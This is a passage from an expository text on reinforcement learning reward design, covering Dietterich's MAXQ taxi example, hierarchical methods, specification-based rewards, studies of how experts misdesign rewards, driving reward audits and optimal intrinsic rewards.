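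The designer also cannot simply use the ideal potential, which is the optimal value of each state. Knowing those values means knowing how well the best policy does from every state, and a designer who knows that has nearly solved the task. The learner may still have to find out what its actions do. Someone who knew the value of every lean angle and handlebar position would not yet know which push on the handlebars leads from a bad state to a better one. In the corridor, where each action has an obvious effect, nothing would be left to learn.

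In practice, the designer has to work from an estimate. Laud proposed two ways to use incomplete knowledge. The designer can reward approximate subgoals, or let the learner's experience fill in the shaping reward during training, as Laud and DeJong had done with the walker. Someone must still name the subgoals or choose the form of the function.

The designer also still has to choose activation conditions, although they take a different form. Matarić switched her homing estimator on when a robot picked up a puck. Under the rule, the potential itself has to depend on whether the robot is carrying a puck. For instance, it could be minus the distance from home when the robot has a puck and a fixed number when it doesn't. If that number is 0, a robot that picks up a puck eight steps from home goes from a potential of 0 to −8 and loses 7.2 points for doing the right thing. If it is −20, the same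 robot gains 12.8 points. The theorem guarantees the same best policy in both cases, but in the first, the shaping strongly discourages the robot from picking up pucks early in learning.

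## A simulated taxi and other tasks whose structure is written down in advance

A potential scores the states of a task but doesn't divide the task into parts. A designer who knows the parts can specify them too. OBELIX's task was divided this way, but no credit passed between its three behaviours. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) described MAXQ, a method that passes credit up through a tree of subtasks, and proved what kind of policy it converges to. His main example is a simulated taxi.

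### The taxi and its tree

The taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid with a few walls. Four of the squares are marked red, green, blue and yellow. The simulator randomly picks the passenger's location and destination from these four, and the taxi's starting square from the whole grid. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger, or put the passenger down. It loses 1 point for every action and 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. It gets 20 points for a delivery.

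The taxi can be in 25 positions and the passenger in 5 (the four marked squares and the taxi itself), and there are 4 destinations, which makes 500 states. Ordinary Q-learning, which Dietterich calls "flat" because it has no hierarchy, stores a value for each of the six actions in each state, so it needs a table of 3,000 values.

Dietterich divided the task into four subtasks. For each one, he wrote down when it ends and which actions or other subtasks it may use.

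| Subtask | Ends when | May use |
|---|---|---|
| Root (the whole task) | The taxi has delivered the passenger | Get, Put |
| Get | The passenger is in the taxi | Navigate to the passenger, pick up |
| Put | The passenger is no longer in the taxi | Navigate to the destination, put down |
| Navigate | The taxi is at its target | North, south, east, west |

The end conditions leave the learner no real choice at the top of the tree, because Get cannot run with a passenger on board and Put cannot run without one. The tree also fixes the targets, since Get can navigate only to the passenger and Put only to the destination. The learner still has to work out how to get around the walls and that it should drive to the passenger before trying to pick anyone up.

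All the levels of a MAXQ learner learn at once. Dietterich proved that the higher levels can learn before the subtasks below them have converged, as long as those subtasks converge eventually. Dorigo and Colombetti, by contrast, trained their robots' basic behaviours first and froze them before training the module above.

### One value in four pieces

MAXQ stores two kinds of number. V(a, s) is the total reward the learner expects while it carries out a, which may be a single action or a whole subtask, from state s until a ends. C(i, s, a) is the completion value, which is the reward it then expects from the end of a until the end of i, the subtask that called it. The value of choosing a within i is the sum of the two:

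Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

If a is a subtask, its V is the value of its best choice one level down. The value of the whole task is therefore the reward for a single action plus one completion value for each level of the tree.

In Dietterich's worked case, the taxi is one square south of red, where the passenger is waiting to go to blue. There is no discounting. The best policy starts with a move north, and the pieces are:

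- −1 for the move itself
- 0 for completing Navigate, because the taxi has arrived
- −1 for completing Get, which takes one pickup
- 12 for completing the whole task, made up of seven moves to blue, one action to put the passenger down, and the 20 points for delivery.

They add up to 10, which is also what we get by counting ten actions and one delivery.

If the taxi had started four squares from red, the drive would have lost 4 points instead of 1, and the total would have been 7. Nothing above Navigate in the tree would have changed. A flat table has separate entries for the two starting squares, so the learner has to work out the points lost on the trip from red to blue for each.

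### What each subtask can ignore

The split saves memory only through state abstraction, Dietterich's term for leaving out whatever makes no difference to a given subtask. Without it, every subtask distinguishes all 500 states, and the MAXQ table has 14,000 values, more than four times as many as the flat table.

The best route to the red square doesn't depend on whether the taxi has a passenger or where the passenger wants to go. Navigate therefore needs 400 values (25 squares, 4 targets and 4 moves) instead of 8,000. The penalty for a single move is always 1, so four values replace 2,000. The taxi is always at the pickup point when Get ends, so the completion value after Get depends only on where the passenger was and wants to go, which takes 16 values instead of 500. With all such reductions, the taxi task needs 632 values.

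The designer needs to know which variables matter to each subtask, and a small change to the task can change which ones do. For example, the simplification for Get, which leaves out the taxi's starting position, depends on having no discount factor. With discounting, a longer drive to the passenger would reduce the value of the later 20 points, so the starting position would matter.

In another of Dietterich's examples, the taxi burns fuel and loses 20 points if it runs out. Fuel should be irrelevant to Navigate, since no choice of route within it can fill the tank. But the penalty arrives during a move, and its timing can't be predicted within Navigate without the fuel level. Dietterich has the designer split the reward by hand, assigning the penalty for each move to Navigate and the penalty for running out of fuel to Root, where the decision to refuel is made. He calls the problem of dividing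 the reward among subtasks hierarchical credit assignment. He had found the split easy to make in every task he had studied, but he had no method for making it automatically.

### Learning curves against flat Q-learning

For the experiments, Dietterich made the taxi task harder. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to the left or right. Once the taxi has carried the passenger one square, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3. He averaged 100 training runs for each method and tuned each method's settings separately.

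Every version of MAXQ did better than flat Q-learning at first, because the tree ruled out many pointless actions that carried a penalty, such as trying to put down a passenger mid-drive. But without state abstraction, MAXQ then improved so slowly that flat Q-learning overtook it. With state abstraction, MAXQ reached the best policy the tree allows after about 40,000 actions, and flat Q-learning took roughly twice as many to reach the same level.

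Flat Q-learning eventually did even better. Under the tree, a taxi that has set off for one destination must drive all the way there before it can respond to the passenger's change of mind. Dietterich solved this by letting the learner interrupt its subtasks. At first it could take up to 500 actions before reconsidering, and he lowered the limit by 10 after each attempt until it chose again at every step. The taxi then reached the optimal policy. The tree had helped the taxi learn, but following it strictly afterwards reduced the reward.

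He also tried two mazes. One was a 10-by-10 grid with 12 landmarks, in which the learner had to get from any square to any other. The second, by Ron Parr, was a large building whose hallways and intersections contained obstacles.

| Task | MAXQ without state abstraction | MAXQ with state abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Slower than flat Q-learning | About twice as fast |
| Landmark maze | Much slower than flat Q-learning | About three times as fast |
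| Hallway maze | About ten times as fast | Almost nothing to leave out |

Dividing the taxi task and the landmark maze into subtasks slowed learning unless the subtasks ignored irrelevant variables, so the lasting gain in speed came entirely from ignoring them. This was not true of the hallway maze, where MAXQ learned far faster than the flat learner despite storing about 52,000 values, compared with fewer than 17,000 in the flat table.

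The likely reason is that the tree for the hallway maze contained much more of the solution, including subtasks for following a wall and for backing away from an obstacle. Dietterich also chose the starting values carefully, setting one to about −40 because getting down a hallway takes about 40 steps in the worst case. He found that performance was quite sensitive to these choices. Wiewiora later proved that starting values in ordinary Q-learning can have the same effect as a shaping reward, so part of the tenfold gain may have come from them.

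None of these comparisons gave flat Q-learning a shaping reward. The designer could quickly have written a potential that rose when the passenger got into the taxi, but the experiments did not test how much of the tree's advantage this would have removed.

### Rewards that count only inside a subtask

The taxi's subtasks can end only in success. In the landmark maze, the subtask of going to a landmark also ends if the learner leaves the area around it, and leaving can score better than reaching the landmark. The learner loses 1 point per move, so if it is eight moves from the landmark and three from the edge of the area, it would lose 8 points by reaching the landmark and only 3 by leaving.

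Dietterich therefore lets the designer attach a pseudo-reward to each state in which a subtask can end. He normally used 0 for success and a large fixed penalty, such as −100, for any other ending. Leaving the area then scores −103, so the learner heads for the landmark.

These pseudo-rewards must not reach the rest of the tree. If the subtask that called this one also counted the −100, the learner would avoid an option that took only three moves, and it would be solving a different task from the one it was set. MAXQ therefore keeps two completion values for each choice. The learner uses the one that includes the pseudo-reward to choose actions within the subtask, and the level above uses the one without it.

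Unlike potential-based rewards, pseudo-rewards do not cancel along every path. They are not counted in the final score, but they determine how the learner carries out each subtask, and doing well on a subtask's pseudo-reward can still worsen performance on the whole task.

### When a subtask does well and the whole does badly

Suppose someone has to buy milk and camera film. The best way to buy milk is to go to the nearest shop, but if only a more distant shop sells film, it is quicker to buy both there. Dietterich uses this errand to distinguish two kinds of optimality:

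- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows.
- It is recursively optimal if each subtask does the best it can for itself, given how the subtasks below it behave.

MAXQ converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may buy the milk at the wrong shop.

His numerical example has two rooms connected by two doors. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right one, losing 1 point per move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The designer creates a subtask for leaving the left room and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0. If the robot starts four moves from the upper door and two from the lower one, it takes the lower door to complete the subtask because that door is nearer. The whole trip then takes eight moves, instead of six through the upper door.

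Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one would fix this, since the robot would then compare −6 with −8 and take the upper door. But −2 and −6 are the values of the rest of the journey, so the designer would have to solve the right room first. The ideal potential for shaping has the same drawback.

In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed that the learner start with guesses for these numbers, solve the task, replace the guesses with the values it found, and repeat. They proved that this converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. Dietterich points out that the method requires solving the whole problem many times, so using a hierarchy this way is not always faster than solving it without one.

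If the designer guesses wrong when choosing pseudo-rewards, there is no limit to how much reward the policy can lose. If the square in front of the upper door carried a penalty of a million points, and the designer had used pseudo-rewards to force the robot through that door, a recursively optimal policy would incur that penalty every time.

A subtask's end conditions can also be wrong. In Dietterich's example, the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right room counts leaving the room as a success, as the subtask for the left room does. A door is nearer than the goal from most squares, so the robot leaves the right room, then the left room, and repeats this forever, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. The remedy is for the right room's subtask to count only reaching the goal as a success. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and, in complicated tasks, hard to avoid.

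He accepted the weaker kind of optimality because it makes subtasks reusable. A robot that has learned to leave the left room by the nearest door can use that skill wherever the goal is. If the subtask had to choose the best door for each goal, it could no longer ignore the goal's position. Most of the speed in two of his three tasks came from ignoring variables, so this was a reasonable trade-off, provided someone checks how much the final policy loses.

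### Options and abstract machines

Other hierarchical methods developed at the same time required different knowledge from the designer. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) used options, which are policies for parts of the task, each with rules for where it can start and when it stops. The learner treats each option as a single choice. In the simple form that Dietterich describes, the programmer writes each option's policy in full or obtains it from separate training, and the learner only decides which option to run next. Matarić's foraging robots similarly chose among ready-made behaviours.

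Parr and Russell (1998) used hierarchies of abstract machines, which are partial programs. The programmer specifies what to do where this is known and marks a choice point where the learner must decide. For the hallway maze, Parr wrote a top-level machine that has a choice of direction at each intersection. The machines below it get the learner out of the intersection and down the hallway by following walls or by stepping back from an obstacle and moving five steps sideways. The learner chooses only the direction and which of these manoeuvres to use. By Parr's count, learning these choices required 4,300 values.

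| Method | What the designer writes for each part | What the learner finds | What it converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A full policy and a stopping rule | Which option to run next | The best combination of the given options |
| Abstract machines | A program with choice points | What to do at each choice point | The best policy the program allows |
| MAXQ | An end condition, the permitted actions and a pseudo-reward | How to carry out each part, and when | The best policy for each part taken separately |

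For methods lower in the table, the designer writes less of the behaviour and more about its purpose, which isn't always easier. Dietterich had trouble translating "one step back, then five steps sideways" into MAXQ, because a MAXQ subtask has to end when something in the world changes and cannot count its own steps. He replaced it with the aim of getting at least one square back and three squares sideways, and had to store the starting position so that the learner could tell when it had reached that goal. A designer who knows a useful manoeuvre but not exactly what it achieves would do better with a machine or an option.

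Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that a learner that can use single actions alongside its options will converge to the optimal policy of the original task, even if the designer's routines are poor. But the extra choices make it hard to say whether the options speed up learning, and they may even slow it down.

### Writing requirements instead of subtasks

In more recent work, the designer describes a successful attempt and a program turns the description into rewards. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of requirements for a robot, which the designer sorts into safety, target and comfort requirements. For example, a car might have to stay off the walls, complete a lap and steer smoothly, in that order of importance.

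If the designer added up a score for each requirement, enough smooth driving could offset a collision. *HPRS* prevents this by making the reward for the target depend on safety, and the reward for comfort depend on both. It then uses the total as a potential. On eight robot benchmarks, Berducci and colleagues found that their method converged faster than earlier ways of deriving rewards from requirements, and that it needed no hand-tuned weights. Comfort requirements helped when they agreed with the safety and target requirements, and the robots ignored them when they conflicted. The designer still has to state each requirement as something the robot can measure and decide which class it belongs to.

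Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, use linear temporal logic, a formal language that, unlike a ranking, expresses order in time, with terms such as "eventually" and "until". In one example, the task is to collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order without touching a yellow one. A program converts the formula into a small chart of stages and works out how far each stage is from completion. The distance is 2 with no flags, 1 with either flag and 0 with both. Touching the yellow flag leads to a stage with no way out, which has a distance of 15. The learner's reward is the reduction in distance, so each flag earns 1 point.

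The formula contains nothing about where the flags are, and this can mislead the learner. In their example, an attempt lasts at most 25 steps and γ is 0.9. Kwon and colleagues compare three policies:

| Policy | Return when each flag pays 1 | Return after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then too far from orange to finish | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue flag 4 steps later | 0.34 | 13.85 |
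| Straight to the yellow flag in 5 steps | 0 | 0 |

The policy that completes the task comes second, because its rewards arrive later. Adding a small penalty for each step spent in the same stage made matters worse, because the best policy was then to touch the yellow flag as soon as possible to end the penalties.

They solve this by revising the distances during training. If too few attempts succeed, the program raises the distance of every stage the learner has already reached, and of all those farther from completion, by the same large amount, which is 100 in the example. Moving from no flags to one still earns 1 point, but the last flag now earns 101, which makes finishing the task clearly the best policy.

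A potential based on the original distances would have avoided the mistake. If only completion earns a reward, the policy that collects both flags has a return of 0.135 and the other two have 0, and potential-based shaping preserves that order. But Kwon and colleagues also want a learner to do as much as it can when the task turns out to be impossible, and preserving the order is then a drawback. Suppose a robot has to bring coffee and mail to an office whose door is blocked. Every policy earns 0 for the task, so potential-based shaping ranks one that fetches both items no higher than one that crashes immediately. A designer who prefers the first policy has a goal that the task's reward doesn't include.

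Kwon and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including a version of the taxi, each in normal, noisy and impossible forms. It generally learned sooner and better than earlier methods that combined stages with potential-based shaping, and those methods failed to learn effectively in the impossible versions. The test score gave a point for each subgoal, and the new rewards also encourage reaching subgoals, so some advantage on that score was to be expected. The exception was the noisy office, where two of the older methods did better. Kwon and colleagues suggest that, as in the milk and film problem, their learner had settled for the nearest coffee, which left it with a longer route to everything else.

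### A map drawn by an expert

A person can also supply the missing geography. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, ask an expert for a simplified model of the task. The learner controls a small simulated object that moves continuously and can drag things with a magnet. In one task it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room, which takes hundreds of steps with no reward until the end. The expert's model might divide the floor into squares and list a few large actions, such as moving to the next square, picking up the key and opening the door.

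The model is small enough for an ordinary route-finding program to solve. The method uses the negative of the number of large actions still needed in the solution as the shaping potential. It also gives the learner the next square on the route as a subgoal, along with its sensor readings. One policy learns to reach whatever subgoal it receives, so it can be used in a new layout without more training.

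A route-finding program can handle the hairpin corridor because it measures distance along the path around the wall. One of the test tasks is such a U-shaped maze. But the expert has to supply the positions of the walls, which a temporal-logic formula does not need.

Jewett and Saisubramanian tested models with two levels of detail, one made of squares and a simpler one made of rooms. The room model takes less work to draw, but its potential changes only when the learner enters a new room, so within a large room the shaping reward is the same for a step towards the door as for a step away from it. They report that their method learned from less experience and completed more tasks than the earlier hierarchical methods they compared it with. Because they use the expert's model only as a potential and as extra information, they also proved that a poor model does not change the best policy, provided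 the learning algorithm converges.

### Rules that stay fixed and rules that change

The rewards in both methods seem to change as the learner trains, but for different reasons. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes state-dependent variation, in which a fixed rule gives different rewards in different situations, from parametric revision, in which the rule changes during training.

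Matarić's homing estimator was a fixed rule. It switched on when a robot picked up a puck and worked the same way on every trip. The expert's map is also fixed for a given task. The program chooses a new subgoal whenever the learner enters a new square, and plans again if the learner strays, but the same position always has the same potential. The flag rewards, however, can change even when nothing in the world has changed. Collecting the second flag earns 1 point before a revision and 101 afterwards.

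The distinction matters because the classical guarantee for shaping assumes a potential that does not vary over time. Revising the reward also makes some of the learner's existing value estimates wrong. For example, a tabular learner with α = 0.5 may have correctly valued the step to the last flag at 1. If a revision raises the correct value to 101, the learner has to collect that flag seven more times before its estimate is within a point of the new value, and the estimates for earlier steps lag further behind. If each new revision arrives before the estimates have caught up, they never match the current reward. Kwon and colleagues found that tasks which could be completed benefited from longer intervals between revisions. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between revision speed and learning stability as unresolved.

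Revision can use experience to correct a designer's mistake, such as treating two flags as equally easy to reach. The designer then has to decide how often to revise, by how much, and what success rate is too low. Kwon and colleagues give rules of thumb for the interval and the size of the increase, but say the best settings can depend on the task.

### Less knowledge or different knowledge?

Someone who writes "collect both flags and avoid the yellow one" does not have to choose reward values, measure distances or check for loops that an agent could repeat to collect reward. This saves work for a designer who knows the stages of a task but not how much reward each should earn. A reader can also compare the sentence with what its author wanted, which is much harder to do with a list of weights.

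Something also has to detect each event named in the formula. This is simple in a grid, but OBELIX could not do it because its sonar could not tell a box from a wall. The designer also has to get the logic right, and the robot that kept leaving both rooms shows that a natural-looking end condition can cause as much trouble as a badly chosen reward. Any knowledge of the world that the specification omits must come from somewhere else, which in these examples was an expert's map or revising the rewards after repeated failure.

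A specification is also little help when the difficulty lies within a single stage. "Reach the goal without falling" describes the bicycle task well, but it has only one stage, so a reward for progress through stages would arrive only at the goal, a kilometre away. A robot searching for its first puck faces the same problem. Both tasks need a measure of progress that changes from moment to moment, which a list of stages does not provide.

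So the knowledge is mostly different, and there is less of it only where each stage is short enough for the learner to complete without further help. Dietterich acknowledged relying on the programmer for the whole structure, and hoped that later research would automate most of that work. He suggested that a program might look for bottlenecks that every route has to pass through, such as doorways. He expected more difficulty with subgoals like the 12 landmarks in his maze. The designer had placed these arbitrarily on the grid, and they made learning faster but the learner's routes slightly longer.

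## How well people design rewards by hand

Every method so far requires a person to decide what to reward and how much. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how often specialists get these decisions wrong. Of 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a learner with it, watched what the learner did and adjusted the numbers. In a separate test, 30 people chose rewards for a small task with only four reward values to set. Sixteen of them chose values that gave the most reward to a wrong policy in at least some layouts of the task.

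### Four numbers for eating and drinking

In the Hungry Thirsty task, food lies in one corner of a small grid and water in another. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the learner is not hungry. The learner is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. A good learner therefore eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and returns to the food.

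The participants came from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, but seven were advanced undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and anyone whose learner finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus. The reward assigned one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the learner was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added rewards of their own.

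With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards led to the right best policy. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant's reward shows why the distance matters:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1 |

A learner that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 a step. If it reaches the food before it gets thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps at 1 instead of 0.5, gaining 5. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty, earning −0.05 a step instead of 0.5. If the food is three steps away, the walk back loses 1.65 and the trip is worthwhile. If the food is nine steps away, the walk back loses 4.95, almost the whole gain, and on about six trips in ten the learner gets thirsty before it reaches the food. The best policy is then to stay at the water and go hungry for the whole attempt,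 which scores almost nothing. The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

The four numbers rank the situations sensibly, and most participants chose their numbers by ranking. Booth and colleagues found that 83% talked about how good each situation was compared with the others, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The same oversight had allowed the bicycle to collect reward by riding in circles. A potential would have prevented the problem here by taking back the reward for not being thirsty when thirst returned, but four fixed numbers cannot deduct reward for leaving a situation.

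The 53% failure rate comes from one task and one hour's work, so it is not an estimate for reward design in general. The rate is still high for such a small task, in which anyone could have used the exact score as the reward.

### A reward that suits one algorithm

The reward a designer chooses by trial and error also depends on the algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning with 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the learner scored. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the ranking changed almost completely. Agreement between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement arises because changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward, and not only how quickly a learner finds it.

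They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. All of these rewards made the correct policy optimal in the easy layouts. Agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, though most of these figures are uncertain because there were so few rewards. With one of the rewards, one algorithm reached a total score of 232,055 over 5,000 training attempts, while another reached a score of 107.

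Booth and colleagues report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward, fitting it too closely to one algorithm or its settings. This figure is weaker evidence because they counted any participant who had tried and dropped a reward that beat the final one by 20,000 points with any of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 attempts, that is only four steps per attempt. They also didn't test with the participant's own settings, so they would have counted someone who had simply chosen a poor reward.

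The experiments with thousands of rewards don't have this weakness. They matter for research that compares algorithms, because a reward tuned with one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage over others when the same reward is used to compare them.

### What published driving rewards would accept

Rewards are harder to design for driving than for a grid world because nobody can write down the true score for a drive, which depends on progress, safety, the law, fuel, comfort and the effect on everyone nearby. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for a reward function and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It examines ten of these closely, usually with details obtained by writing to their authors.

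| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving, without a guarantee that this is safe? | 13 of 19 papers paid for a way of driving, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Can a learner exploit a loophole? | One car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of speed |
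| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Does the paper describe the task in full? | 9 of 10 left something out |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward and failing any of the others as a warning.

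The first check follows standard textbooks, which advise designers to reward the outcome they want, not the behaviour they think will achieve it. The driving papers rewarded behaviour such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

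For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 4 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 4 = 1 point and the parked car gets 0, so the reward ranks crashing above staying parked.

Raising the penalty to 8 fixes that comparison, but driving still scores higher than parking for any car that averages more than 8 kilometres between crashes. With this simple reward, driving and parking score equally when the average number of kilometres between crashes equals the penalty, so a designer who would accept no more than one crash in 100,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 100,000. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for nine published rewards and compared it with estimates for American drivers.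 Even under the strictest reward, driving would have scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody, and the others were for research rather than public roads. A small penalty also helps with training. A beginner crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn, correctly, that it is better off not driving at all, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or training with a smaller penalty that rises to the realistic value as the car improves, while still measuring the car against the realistic penalty throughout.

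*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of driving research published three years later, repeats the complaint that researchers pay too little attention to reward design. It also points out that good driving depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, which makes a single fixed reward harder to write.

### One environment at a time

A designer usually wants one reward that works in many environments, but a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combined them with a program.

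Suppose a robot has to cross maps with different kinds of ground. On a map with grass and rocks, the designer gives grass a reward of −1 and rocks −3. On a map with rocks and water, the designer gives rocks −1 and water −2. Only the ratios within each map affect the robot's route, so it would be a mistake to average the two differing rewards for rocks. Rewards of −1 for grass, −3 for rocks and −6 for water keep both ratios and produce the right routes on both maps.

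The program looks for values like these. It assumes that the designer is good, though not perfect, at finding a reward that produces the right route on the map in question. If θ stands for a possible set of true values, the probability that the designer would write a particular reward on a particular map is proportional to

exp(β × true reward, under θ, of the route that the written reward produces)

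where β expresses how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities, each scaled to add up to 1 over all the rewards the designer might have written, across the maps shows which values of θ fit all the written rewards best. The robot then plans with the average of the likely values.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with people they had recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In one study, 30 people moved sliders until a robot's path across a grid matched a path on the screen. Each did this for five maps at once and for the same five maps separately. In another, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Over the two studies, designing separately had these effects on average:

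- The work took 51.4% less time.
- People rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.
- In new environments, the robot lost 69.8% less reward compared with the best possible path.

Some of the improvement in quality might have come from the program's inference rather than from dividing the work. To check this, Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the rewards people designed for all the maps together. This improved those rewards on the grid maps, but the rewards designed separately still did significantly better.

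In further experiments, designing a reward separately for each map had the clearest advantage when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of ground. With only two, the trade-offs were trivial with either method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. Designing separately saved a significant amount of time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although people still found it easier and got better results.

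Unlike most designers, the participants could see the correct path and immediately compare the robot's path with it. A designer normally has to decide what the correct behaviour is, and may have to wait hours to see what a learner does with a reward. Designing a separate reward for each environment also helps only with the environments the designer thinks of. In the Hungry Thirsty study, someone who never looked at the opposite-corner layout would have had no reason to write a different reward for it.

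*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which Ratner and colleagues later built on, addresses this problem. In its main example, a designer rewards a robot according to the kinds of terrain she knows about, but the robot then encounters lava. Its terrain classifier produces meaningless output, so the reward for crossing is arbitrary and the robot may drive in. The method treats the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. In an unfamiliar environment, the robot can consider what else she might have wanted and act cautiously.

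### When a different reward serves the goal better

The checks for driving rewards treat most departures from the true goal with suspicion. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for departing from it on purpose. A learner with a short life, a poor memory or a faulty model of the world may serve the designer's goal better if it pursues something else. They therefore separate the designer's goal, which scores the learner's whole life, from the reward the learner receives. The best reward R* is the one that leads to the highest average score:

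R* = argmax over R of E[ score of the learner's life when it learns from R ]

Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), illustrates this with a learner on a 6-by-6 grid that has worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values each worm eaten at 0.04 and each fish eaten at 1. To eat a fish, the learner must first carry a worm to it without eating the worm. Sorg varied the learner's lifespan and searched for the best reward for each lifespan.

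| Length of life in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | High | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | High |

The learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In a life of 25,000 steps, it could earn up to 1,000 points by eating a worm at every step. To earn as much after spending 12,000 steps learning to fish, it would have to catch a fish every 13 steps for the rest of its life. In lives of medium length, learning to fish therefore wastes time, and the best reward punishes eating fish, which the designer values most. In longer lives, fishing is worth learning, and punishing the learner for eating worms stops it from eating its bait. When Sorg used the designer's own values, shifted up or down by the best constant, the learner switched from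 worms to fish only once lives reached about 40,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues found a larger effect with a simulated bird that searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. The bird plans with a model that ignores where it has already looked, so it expects to find food where it has eaten before.

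| Reward | Average number of worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly for actions it has not tried recently, plus some for eating | 408.7 |

The bird did worse when rewarded for the designer's exact goal than when given no reward. Potential-based shaping could not have solved this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy under the bird's faulty model was the one that got it stuck. The reward for untried actions changes the bird's objective for its whole life and makes it search the corridors systematically.

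These gains depend on the learner's limits. Sorg used a version of the task in which the bird could see the worm and plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Eight steps were always enough to reach food, so a bird that could plan that far would gain nothing from a different reward.

An added reward can help in Hungry Thirsty too. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for the best four reward values in a version of the task without a time limit. The best reward they found gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it also encouraged drinking. But the difference was only 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the participant's reward, and being hungry always gave a negative reward, so a learner could not earn a positive reward by staying at the water.

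### Why someone still has to state the goal

The search for a better reward needs the designer's goal from the start, because it scores every candidate against that goal. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 rewards for a learner that finds food in boxes. For each reward, they simulated whole lifetimes and counted how often the learner ate. The best rewards also rewarded opening boxes, which was not part of the goal, but the search could find that this helped only because someone had already chosen eating as the goal.

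Singh and colleagues also chose which features the reward could depend on. They included how recently the bird had tried an action because they already suspected that the bird needed to explore persistently. The search found how much weight to give this feature, but it could not have used a feature they had left out. It also needed a simulator that could run thousands of the learner's lifetimes.

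Sorg explicitly assumes that designers know what they want. His example of an incomplete goal is a car that is rewarded for reaching its destination and punished for crashing, and then drives on the hard shoulder because the goal doesn't rule that out. A search based on that goal would only find a reward that made the car better at pursuing it.

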